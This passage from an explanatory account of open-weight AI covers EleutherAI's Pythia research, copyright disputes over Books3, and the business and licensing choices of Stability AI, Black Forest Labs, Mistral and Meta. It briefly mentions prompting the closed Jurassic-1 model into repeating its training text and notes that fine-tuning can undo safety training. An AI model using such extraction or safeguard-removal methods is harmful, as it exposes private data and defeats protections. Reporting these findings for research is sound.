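These terms don't seem to have changed EleutherAI's plans, which already included shrinking the model and publishing it. CoreWeave's interests happened to fit those plans, because a free model creates customers for a company that rents out chips. But the volunteers could not choose their own schedule or scale. By 2021 they had software that could handle 175 billion weights, but they had to wait through a global chip shortage for the hardware to run it.

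People who downloaded the model needed hardware too. Black and colleagues acknowledged that wide access to language models also requires wide access to computing infrastructure. EleutherAI had avoided depending on OpenAI or Microsoft, but it still depended on companies that owned chips, such as CoreWeave. Microsoft later became CoreWeave's largest customer.

### Departures and the non-profit

EleutherAI then began to run short of people. NovelAI and other start-ups had built products on its models, and its members' skills had become valuable. So many leaders left after February 2022 that those who remained sometimes wondered whether the group was finished, according to EleutherAI. Gao joined OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J. The start-up Stability AI hired most of the members who worked on image generation. Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills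 worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

In March 2023 the group announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time. Its backers included Stability AI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the design-software company Canva. Biderman ran it with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. Other organisations now published large models, so EleutherAI said it could turn to the research it had wanted them for. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

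Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, a company that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Leahy became a prominent campaigner against the spread of very powerful AI. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 and has since called for international limits on the compute used in training.

EleutherAI had set a limit on openness from the start. In a 2021 post, it argued that a copy of GPT-3 would be safe to release because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage came from OpenAI's paper, which showed that simply making models bigger worked. Well-funded groups could then build their own, it argued, so secrecy would mostly keep models from researchers with little money. But it also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could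 know what it might do.

The 99% figure was a guess, and the argument is little help in deciding when a model has become too dangerous to publish. It does explain how someone could support releasing GPT-J and later oppose releasing much stronger systems. Leahy had been cautious even earlier, when AI safety researchers persuaded him not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

### Books3 and the Common Pile

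The Pile's documentation led to legal trouble, mostly for companies that used the dataset. The dataset's Books3 section came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the owners of the books had not authorised the site to distribute them. They argued that their own use was lawful in the United States because it was non-commercial, gave the books a different purpose, and required the full text to teach a model long-range connections.

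The non-commercial part of this defence is of little use to a company that trains a product on the same files. In August 2023 an anti-piracy group got Books3 taken offline. A year later, authors sued Anthropic for training on pirated books. Journalists also found subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos in the Pile, and reported that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had used them.

Rights holders could find their work in the dataset because EleutherAI had disclosed its contents. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a US Senate forum that openness had become a liability. She said that every month she spoke with another organisation that wanted to disclose more but held back because the law on copyright and AI training was unclear.

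EleutherAI responded with the Common Pile, which it released with many partners in June 2025. The collection contains about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. The team used it to train two models with seven billion weights each, and they performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of that size from 2023. Developers can therefore build a useful model without taking text from unwilling authors, although these models came two years after comparable ones trained under looser rules.

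### What Pythia lets outsiders study

EleutherAI's Pythia models are among the best tests of the claim that open release allows outside scrutiny, because the group designed them for research rather than products. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate passages removed. Stability AI paid for the compute.

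EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints, or copies, of each model during training. It fed text to every model in the same order, and a published tool shows exactly which passages were used at each step. Researchers can therefore resume training from a checkpoint with different text and compare the outcome with the original, which they cannot do with only API access to a finished model.

Biderman and colleagues used this method to study gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models, using the same text but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. All four then relied less on stereotypes in a test of matching pronouns to occupations. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, switched from favouring stereotypes to going against them. The models' general language ability fell only slightly. Because nothing else in the training had changed, the researchers could be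 confident that the pronouns caused the difference, which they could not have been after comparing two models from different companies.

They also asked whether a model is more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages appeared at a steady rate throughout the training text, much as random events would (a Poisson process), although several of the researchers had expected later passages to be memorised more often. A developer therefore cannot keep private information out of a model's answers by moving it to the beginning or end of the training text.

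A third experiment tested how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to use it correctly. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to correlate with the frequency of the relevant terms after about 45% of training. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern.

Other researchers still use these checkpoints. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of Pythia's memorisation develops in the first 20,000 of about 143,000 training steps, before or while the model learns basic grammar.

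Newer open models allow similar work on safety. Developers often finish a model with preference training, which shows it better and worse answers to teach it to favour the better ones. This can make the model more helpful overall but weaken a safeguard in an untested situation. In September 2026 Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the OLMo models, described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's published preference-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour. Goodfire could have observed the behaviour and looked inside the model with the weights alone, but the training materials let it look for the cause. EleutherAI needed similar control over the data in 2025, when it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on removing dangerous knowledge from training text.

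### How much this reveals about closed models

The strongest closed models are much newer and more capable than Pythia, so findings about Pythia may not apply to them. EleutherAI produced some of the best evidence for this objection. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether smaller Pythia models could be used to predict which passages the 12-billion-weight model would memorise.

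| Smaller model | Share of its memorised passages that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised passages that it identified |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 96% | 20% |
| 1.4 billion weights | 93% | 55% |
| 6.9 billion weights | 88% | 80% |

When a small model had memorised a passage, the large one usually had too. But the small models missed many of the passages that the large one memorised. Even a model more than half its size missed a fifth of them, so finding no memorised private text in a small model is weak evidence that a bigger one won't leak any. These models all shared the same design and training data, whereas a closed model differs in both, usually in ways outsiders don't know.

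Black and colleagues had used similar reasoning to justify releasing GPT-NeoX-20B. They wrote that many of the most interesting abilities appear only above a certain size and that researchers cannot study them in smaller models. This was a good reason to publish 20 billion weights in 2022, but by the same reasoning, such a model may well be too small to stand in for today's best systems.

Some findings do transfer between models. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open models for harmful help in seven areas and found that their willingness depended heavily on the subject. Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied less overall in the same test but showed the same pattern, and both groups were most permissive about scientific fraud and surveillance. Memorisation can also be more predictable in fine-tuning than in pre-training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning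 Language Models* (2026) found that a tool trained on one fine-tuning run could predict what models of other families and sizes would memorise.

Bugaud could check his result on closed models because anyone with access can see whether a model refuses. Outsiders cannot check a finding about internal workings or training data on a closed model. They can only assume that the model works similarly, or trust the company that built it.

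EleutherAI's main reply is that future AI will quite likely have a similar design. In its 2021 post, the group took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a much larger version of the same kind of network, built without radically new ideas. If so, methods for understanding today's open models will be useful later, even when the particular results are not. Researchers can also move to better open models as they appear. For example, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, a team that includes Biderman, used OLMo 3, which has seven billion weights, to map which kinds of training text support social and scientific reasoning.

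Biderman also argues that the alternative is worse. She told the Senate forum that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits, and that their safety filters are better at making a model look safe than at making it safe. She asked the government to fund more public computing so that independent researchers could train and study larger models. EleutherAI already shared a grant of time on a US government supercomputer with two foreign institutes.

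The reply is convincing about methods and about general patterns that show up in many models. It is much weaker for anyone who needs to know whether a particular closed model is safe, since that requires access to the model itself. Open data can occasionally help even with closed models. EleutherAI's members once prompted Jurassic-1, a closed model sold through an API, into repeating parts of its training text. They recognised text from the Pile, and Jurassic-1's developers privately confirmed that they had trained on it, which their paper had not stated.

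## Stability AI and Mistral, start-ups funded to give models away

EleutherAI lost many of its people to companies that could pay them. One of these was Stability AI, a London start-up that raised $101 million in 2022 on the strength of Stable Diffusion, an image generator anyone could download. Mistral, a Paris start-up that makes language models, raised its first funding the next year with a promise to release models openly. Investors expect a return, so both companies needed something to sell besides the models they gave away.

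### Why a published model is hard to sell

Suppose a developer spends $50 million training a model and expects to process 100 trillion tokens for customers before the model goes out of date. It must add 50 cents to the price of every million tokens to recover this. If running the model costs 40 cents per million tokens, the developer has to charge at least 90 cents. Another company can download the model for free, charge 45 cents and make a profit.

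Other companies often charge customers to run Mistral's models. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers Mistral 7B, the company's first model, on a rented Nvidia chip for $0.80 an hour, and the licence does not require Hugging Face to pay Mistral.

A developer that gives its model away can still sell access to a hosted version, hoping that customers prefer the original supplier. Stability tried this with DreamStudio, a website that sold credits for making images. The developer knows its model best and can start selling before anyone else, but customers will rarely pay much extra for these advantages.

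Another answer is a licence that makes the richest users pay. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) excludes any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, unless it buys a commercial licence or uses Mistral's own hosting. Meta's Llama licence is similar but excludes only the very largest companies.

Some developers publish their weaker models and keep the best one closed, as Black Forest Labs does with its image generators. The free models serve partly as advertising. Others sell their engineers' time. Mistral adapts models to a customer's data and installs them on the customer's own machines. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Airbus, ASML and HSBC among more than 125 large companies it supports. Giving away weights does little harm to this kind of business, but the business can grow only as fast as the company hires.

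### Stable Diffusion and its several parents

Björn Ommer's research group at a university in Munich developed the method behind Stable Diffusion with Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York start-up, and described it in a paper in December 2021.

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to a picture. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. Doing this for every pixel takes a lot of compute. The Munich group therefore compressed each image first, so that the model worked on a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers each instead of 512 by 512 pixels with three, a 48-fold reduction.

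Stability supplied the chips for training. Its founder Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, put the cost at about $600,000, a small fraction of the cost of a leading language model. The training images came from an index of web pictures compiled by LAION, a German non-profit.

The partners released Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August 2022. The model ran on a good home graphics card, and its licence allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses. OpenAI's competing image generator, DALL-E 2, still had a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped five weeks later. OpenAI had been letting more people in for months, so Stable Diffusion may only have sped up the change, but supporters of the counterweight argument predict this kind of effect.

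In October 2022 the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led the $101 million round, which valued Stability at about $1 billion. That was a high price for a company whose best-known product, Stable Diffusion, anyone could copy and other people had largely invented. Within days of the round, Runway released version 1.5 of the model on its own. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the files down, then withdrew the request.

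### Stability's losses

Forbes reported that Stability expected about $11 million of revenue in 2023, against $99 million for cloud computing and $54 million for wages and other running costs, or roughly $14 of spending for every dollar of revenue. Besides image generators, the company was training models for language, music, video and 3D objects.

Mostaque's relations with two of his investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, had turned bitter within months, according to *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024). In March 2024 three of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left, including Robin Rombach, the first author of the 2021 paper. Mostaque resigned days later. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that a staff exodus also preceded his resignation.

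Mostaque said leaving was his own decision and he wanted to work on decentralised AI. According to PetaPixel's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns Amid Chaos* (2024), he wrote, "Not going to beat centralized AI with more centralized AI", and added that he was still the majority shareholder. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Stability AI founder and CEO Emad Mostaque resigns*, he took pride in hundreds of millions of downloads, though Stability earned nothing directly from most of them.

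The Information reported that Stability AI lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million, and that it owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers and others. In June a group that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, invested about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt, which meant that cloud companies had unintentionally paid for some of the free models.

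Giving away Stable Diffusion probably cost Stability some revenue, but the company's costs would have bankrupted most businesses with $11 million in sales. People were willing to pay for AI images: Midjourney, which sold subscriptions to a closed image generator in the same years, reportedly took in about $200 million in 2023 without any outside investors. But Midjourney also kept a small staff and worked only on images.

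### Revenue limits

Stability began restricting its licences before Mostaque left. In November 2023 it released a faster image model for non-commercial use only. A month later it introduced paid memberships, at $20 a month for small businesses and a negotiated price for bigger ones.

The memberships caused trouble when Stability published Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users complained that its pictures showed deformed human bodies and that its licence terms were unclear. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model over its licence. In July Stability replaced the terms with a "community licence", under which anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue can use its models commercially for free. Larger businesses need a paid licence.

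These limits affect few hobbyists or small studios. Stability also could not apply them to models it had already published, so any company that disliked the new terms could keep using those models under the old licence.

### Black Forest Labs

Rombach, Esser and their colleague Andreas Blattmann started Black Forest Labs in Germany and launched it in August 2024 with $31 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz. Their first product, FLUX.1, had 12 billion weights and came in three versions.

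| Version | Access | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 pro, the best | API only | Customers pay per image |
| FLUX.1 dev | Downloadable weights | Requires a paid licence |
| FLUX.1 schnell, the fastest | Downloadable weights | Free, under Apache 2.0 |

Black Forest Labs made the two downloadable versions by distillation, training them to imitate a stronger model. Schnell produces a picture in one to four steps instead of dozens, with some loss of quality. Outsiders can build products on it without asking permission, but this gives them no access to the model the company sells.

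The arrangement has attracted customers and money. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay the company $140 million over two years. In December investors put in another $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. The company's second generation of models follows much the same pattern, in which the strongest versions are closed and a small one is released under Apache 2.0.

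Black Forest Labs shows how openness can help newcomers indirectly. Its founders had made their names by publishing a method and a model, which no doubt helped them raise money to compete with their former employer. They still had to train a new model, and they chose to share less of it than they had shared in 2022.

### Mistral closes its best model

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). They soon raised €105 million in a round led by Lightspeed, which had also backed Stability. In September they published Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 license. It had seven billion weights and outscored a version of Meta's Llama 2 almost twice its size on the tests Mistral reported.

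In December 2023 Mistral opened an API that offered its published models and a stronger one whose weights it did not publish. On 26 February 2024 it released Mistral Large, then its best model, only through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also invested €15 million. This was far less than Microsoft had spent on OpenAI, but the deal angered some European politicians because Mistral had recently lobbied for lighter EU rules on open models. Britain's competition authority examined the partnership and decided in May that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

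Over the next year Mistral used a confusing mix of licences. Its *Model weights* page for developers lists many smaller models under Apache 2.0, the code-writing model Codestral under a "non-production" licence, and Mistral Large under a research licence. Mistral could refuse, at its "sole discretion", any use the research licence did not expressly permit. On Hugging Face, a user called mrfakename asked in *License* whether one of the non-production models, which outsiders could study but not use commercially, might become open source. The reply advised people to "Stay away from these models" and quoted a ban on supplying the model commercially, even free of charge.

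### The return to open licences

In January 2025 Mistral said it would use Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models and phase out its research licence. DeepSeek had released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence ten days earlier. Mistral did not fully keep its word, since it released Mistral Medium 3 as a closed model that May.

On 2 December 2025 Mistral released its biggest model, Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. The release included the base model, the version from before fine-tuning, for others to customise. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about the training data, so Large 3 is open-weight rather than open source. But it was the first Mistral Large that was free for commercial use. Microsoft put Large 3 on its cloud too, and this time it needed no permission beyond the licence.

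Mistral has since added conditions again for some models. It used the revenue-limited licence for Devstral 2, a coding model published the same month, and released Mistral Medium 3.5 in 2026 under a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. But it released Mistral Small 4, in March 2026, under plain Apache 2.0.

Mistral Large 4, the current flagship, has about a trillion weights. Mistral first offered it through an API on 6 October 2026 and announced that the weights would follow in about three weeks under a custom licence (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The weights appeared on 29 October.

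Mistral's terms let anyone use, change, retrain and share Large 4, commercially or not, except that a company selling "Model as a Service", directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence for any commercial use (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). The phrase covers services that give outsiders access to the model through an API or hosted endpoint and let them largely control its inputs, settings or training data. Other companies may run Large 4 internally or build it into one feature of their own software without asking Mistral. It is unclear whether the exception covers products that let customers type almost anything.

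Large 4's licence is aimed at the host in the 45-cent example. Database companies such as MongoDB and Elastic had changed their licences for the same reason, after cloud providers started selling their free software as a service. Unlike a revenue limit, the exception leaves a large bank or carmaker free to use the model, but it restricts even a small hosting company.

The exception also weakens customers' threat to leave, which is supposed to keep a supplier's prices down. Cornelißen notes that running the standard version of Large 4 takes eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, so most customers need a host. Mistral, Nvidia and Microsoft all offer the model, but any other hosting company now needs Mistral's agreement to do so. Mistral's price has still fallen, from $1.36 per million input tokens when the preview began to $0.70 after the weights came out. Customers can still switch to a different open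 model, and this probably restrains Mistral more than competition between hosts of Large 4.

### What Mistral sells now

Mistral offers customers independence as much as ability. Its Large 4 model scored 26 on a broad index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Cornelißen. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, and the best closed models scored 58 and 59. Large 4 does better in programming, where it roughly matches the best of the open models Mistral compared it with.

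Pierre Stock, who runs Mistral's science team, told Nolan that clients in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they worry that someone could cut off their access to a closed model. In June 2026 an American export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, which nobody can do to weights a customer has already downloaded.

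Mensch also makes the political case. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, reports that when the company published Large 4, Mensch called open source "essential to ensure state-of-the-art AI does not end up concentrated" among a few actors. In July he had warned businesses that closed providers keep their data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that this pitch "ends at Mistral's door". Mensch's own interest doesn't make the warning wrong, but Mistral's licence now limits who may compete to host its best model.

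Investors still pay for much of this. Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that sales were running at more than $400 million a year. In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, Samsung led the round and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has about €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission so that large European technology firms need not raise money abroad. Nvidia, which makes the chips Mistral trains on, also invested.

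Mistral is spending some of the money on data centres. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out plans for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times the size of the cluster on which it trained Large 4. This could give European customers an alternative to the American cloud companies. The plans also suggest that Mistral does not expect to rely solely on models, which rivals can download, and wants a share of the hardware business.

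### Whether commercial pressure always closes models

| Year | Company | What was open | What it sold | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stability AI | Stable Diffusion, including for business | Image credits and an API | Coatue, Lightspeed |
| 2023 | Stability AI | Most image models; a new fast one for non-commercial use only | API, then memberships | Earlier investors, Intel |
| 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B and Mixtral, for any use | API, including a closed model | Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz |
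| 2024 | Stability AI | New models, free below $1 million in revenue | Business licences, API | Rescue investors, unpaid suppliers |
| 2024 | Mistral | Small models; second Mistral Large for research | Closed Mistral Large, licences | General Catalyst, Microsoft |
| 2025 | Stability AI | New models on the 2024 terms | Licences, tools for media companies | Investors including WPP |
| 2025 | Mistral | Large 3 for any use; Devstral 2 with a revenue limit | Closed Medium 3, hosting, private deployment | ASML |
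| 2026 | Mistral | Large 4, except for companies that sell hosting | Hosting, data-centre capacity, private deployment | Samsung, EU-backed fund |

Commercial pressure does not always lead companies to restrict their models. OpenAI and Stability both became more restrictive as their bills grew, and Mistral seemed to be following them in 2024. But by December 2025 Mistral had more investors to satisfy and a far larger model to pay for, and it released that model on freer terms than the previous one.

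A narrower claim fits the evidence better, which is that companies restrict whatever competes with what they sell. In early 2024 Mistral sold access to a model that, by its own figures, was second only to GPT-4, and publishing the weights would have let rival hosts sell the same product. Its models now trail the best closed ones by a wide margin, so few customers would choose them for ability alone. Many customers want control over the model, so open weights help Mistral sell to them. Mistral blocks hosting, the one use that takes revenue away from it.

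If this is right, Mistral would be tempted to close its best model again if it caught up with the leaders. That is speculation from one company's behaviour, and competition is a simpler explanation for Mistral's return to open releases. Once Chinese developers gave away strong models, a closed model of similar quality became hard to sell. Both explanations could be true, and in both Mistral publishes because it is behind.

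Stability's collapse also shows what users keep when a sponsor fails. People who had downloaded Stable Diffusion still had the model after the company ran out of money, whereas customers of a closed service might have lost theirs. But they had to wait for somebody else to pay for training a better one. Stable Diffusion's inventors eventually built one at Black Forest Labs and offered the best version only through an API.

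## Meta, from Llama to a closed model

Stability and Mistral needed something to sell besides the models they gave away. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, already sold advertising, which brought in about 98% of its $135 billion revenue in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025 it used some of that money to train Llama, a series of language models that anyone could eventually download. Llama became the best-known name in open-weight AI. In April 2026 Meta launched a closed model instead, and four months later it began publishing weights again.

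### The research release and the leak

Meta announced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's researchers had trained fairly small models on an unusually large amount of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens, because small models are cheaper to run. The version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size.

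Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights. Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week after the release, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download directly from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies but had no way to get the files back.

Outsiders quickly built on LLaMA. Within three weeks of the announcement, Gerganov had it running on laptops with llama.cpp. A Stanford group then spent less than $600 to make a chatbot called Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest version on 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model. The group soon took its public demo offline, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

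On 6 June 2023 the leaders of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said Meta seemed to have done little to assess the risks of releasing LLaMA and should have foreseen that a model it handed out so freely would spread. As an example, they said LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, a request that ChatGPT refused.

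The example shows little marginal risk, since a con artist can write such a note without help. The senators had a stronger argument about the leak. Meta had relied on an application form and a licence, and a single dishonest or careless recipient could get around both.

### Llama 2 and its licence

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its terms, including businesses. The largest version had 70 billion weights. Unlike LLaMA, Llama 2 also came in chat versions that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests.

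One of the two unusual conditions in Llama 2's licence required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Meta counted users in the month before Llama 2 came out, so a start-up that grew past the limit later could keep using the model. In practice, the clause applied to a few existing giants such as Google and Apple, so it gave small companies an advantage over Meta's main rivals.

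Big cloud companies could still offer Llama by making a deal with Meta. That July, Zuckerberg told investors that firms reselling the model should pay Meta part of the revenue. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta shared revenue with some of Llama's hosts.

The other condition prohibited anyone from using Llama 2's outputs to improve a different language model. A newcomer could build a product on Llama but could not use distillation to create an independent competitor. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required developers to begin the resulting model's name with "Llama", which advertised Meta's model.

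Because of these restrictions, the Open Source Initiative wrote in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. Meta kept using the term. From September 2024, it also refused to license its image-handling Llama models to people and companies based in the European Union, because it considered the EU's rules too unpredictable. They could still use products that others had built with these models, but could not build their own.

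### Why Meta gave models away

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness on 23 July 2024, in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta published it alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time.

Zuckerberg's main commercial worry was depending on a competitor's technology. Entrepreneur reported that he considered Apple's control over its platform a major reason to support open AI. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Apple decides which apps may appear on its phones, takes a cut of many sales and has blocked features Meta wanted to offer. If Meta's future products ran on a competitor's closed model, that competitor could impose similar restrictions and fees.

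Zuckerberg said Meta gave Llama away because it would improve faster if other companies made tools and chips for it. He pointed to Meta's data-centre designs, which the company had shared through the Open Compute Project. Suppliers adopted them as a standard, and he said this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

He also argued that publishing cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. Closed developers depend on that revenue. If one charged $10 for a job that an outside host could do with Llama for $3, it would have to cut its price or lose customers, and either way it would have less money to train its next model. Meta would still earn its advertising revenue. Giving away something that rivals sell is likely to weaken them, though Zuckerberg did not say that he wanted to do this to OpenAI or Google.

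Zuckerberg also made a safety argument, similar to the one Musk and Altman made in 2015. He expected large institutions with more compute to restrain small groups that misuse AI. He doubted that closed models would keep the technology from China, because a model's files fit on a thumb drive and American companies are not secure enough to stop a determined spy.

Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would release its models openly as long as doing so helped the company and seemed responsible.

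### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

In March 2025 Meta said people had downloaded Llama models a billion times. Llama 4, which Meta released in April, disappointed many of those users. It came in two versions, Scout with 109 billion weights and Maverick with 400 billion. Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a different version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta denied separate accusations that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Meta also described a much bigger model, Behemoth, but did not release it.

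Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI far more capable than people "as broadly as possible", but he expected such AI to raise new safety problems and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had changed much. But he added that some models were now so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors.

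Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights private. It powered the Meta AI assistant, and a few partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) observed that this made Muse Spark even less accessible than rivals' closed models, which any customer could pay to use. But Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the Muse family would include new open-source models.

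Many developers saw the launch as a loss. The software engineer Addy Osmani, who collected their reactions in the summer, credited Meta with making open weights mainstream and hoped it would reconsider.

Safety does not explain the decision well. *Life After Llama* describes a model that led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks done with little supervision. Safety researchers worry most about these abilities because a criminal could use them to break into computers. Meta also published a stronger version six months later.

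A commercial explanation fits better. Meta had spent heavily to catch up, and publishing Muse Spark immediately would have let every competitor examine it.

### What Meta began to sell

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened the Meta Model API, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as the company's first paid access to its models. Zuckerberg could no longer say that Meta did not sell access. Meta competed on price, charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

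In September it added a personal assistant, also called Muse, that can work on tasks unsupervised for long periods. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it is free for most people, while heavy users pay $20 or $100 a month. Wang said these subscriptions help pay for compute. The assistant has no ads, though Meta is considering ways to earn money from shopping.

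Advertising still pays for most of what Meta does, so it can afford to give away models more easily than OpenAI or Mistral can. But an outside company that hosts Meta's best model can now take customers from Meta's own API, which did not exist in 2024.

### The return to open weights

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model and released it under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence, which has no user limit or naming rule, as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". The model is fairly weak by current standards. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* puts it slightly behind Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 on an independent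 index.

On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It had launched the model with closed weights five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks. They took a little over nine weeks to appear.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the model on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It fits in the combined memory of two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, and several companies host it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is Muse Spark 1.2.

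Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it would run without the company's filters. This training may stop casual misuse, though fine-tuning can still undo it.

Mozilla's September 2026 report mentions an unnamed major American lab that had returned to open weights. The lab is almost certainly Meta, which had returned a month earlier. OpenAI had also gone back to publishing weights, but a year before Meta.

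| Date | Model | Largest version | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | 65 billion weights | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Commercial use below 700 million users; no training other models on its outputs |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Same user limit; training on outputs allowed under a naming rule |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 400 billion | Much the same, but no licence for EU developers |
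| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Not disclosed | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Not disclosed | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Custom licence with a revenue limit |

Meta therefore now has much the same arrangement as Black Forest Labs. Three days before Muse Spark Open, it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin but placed it behind two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He estimated that Meta and another new entrant, Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

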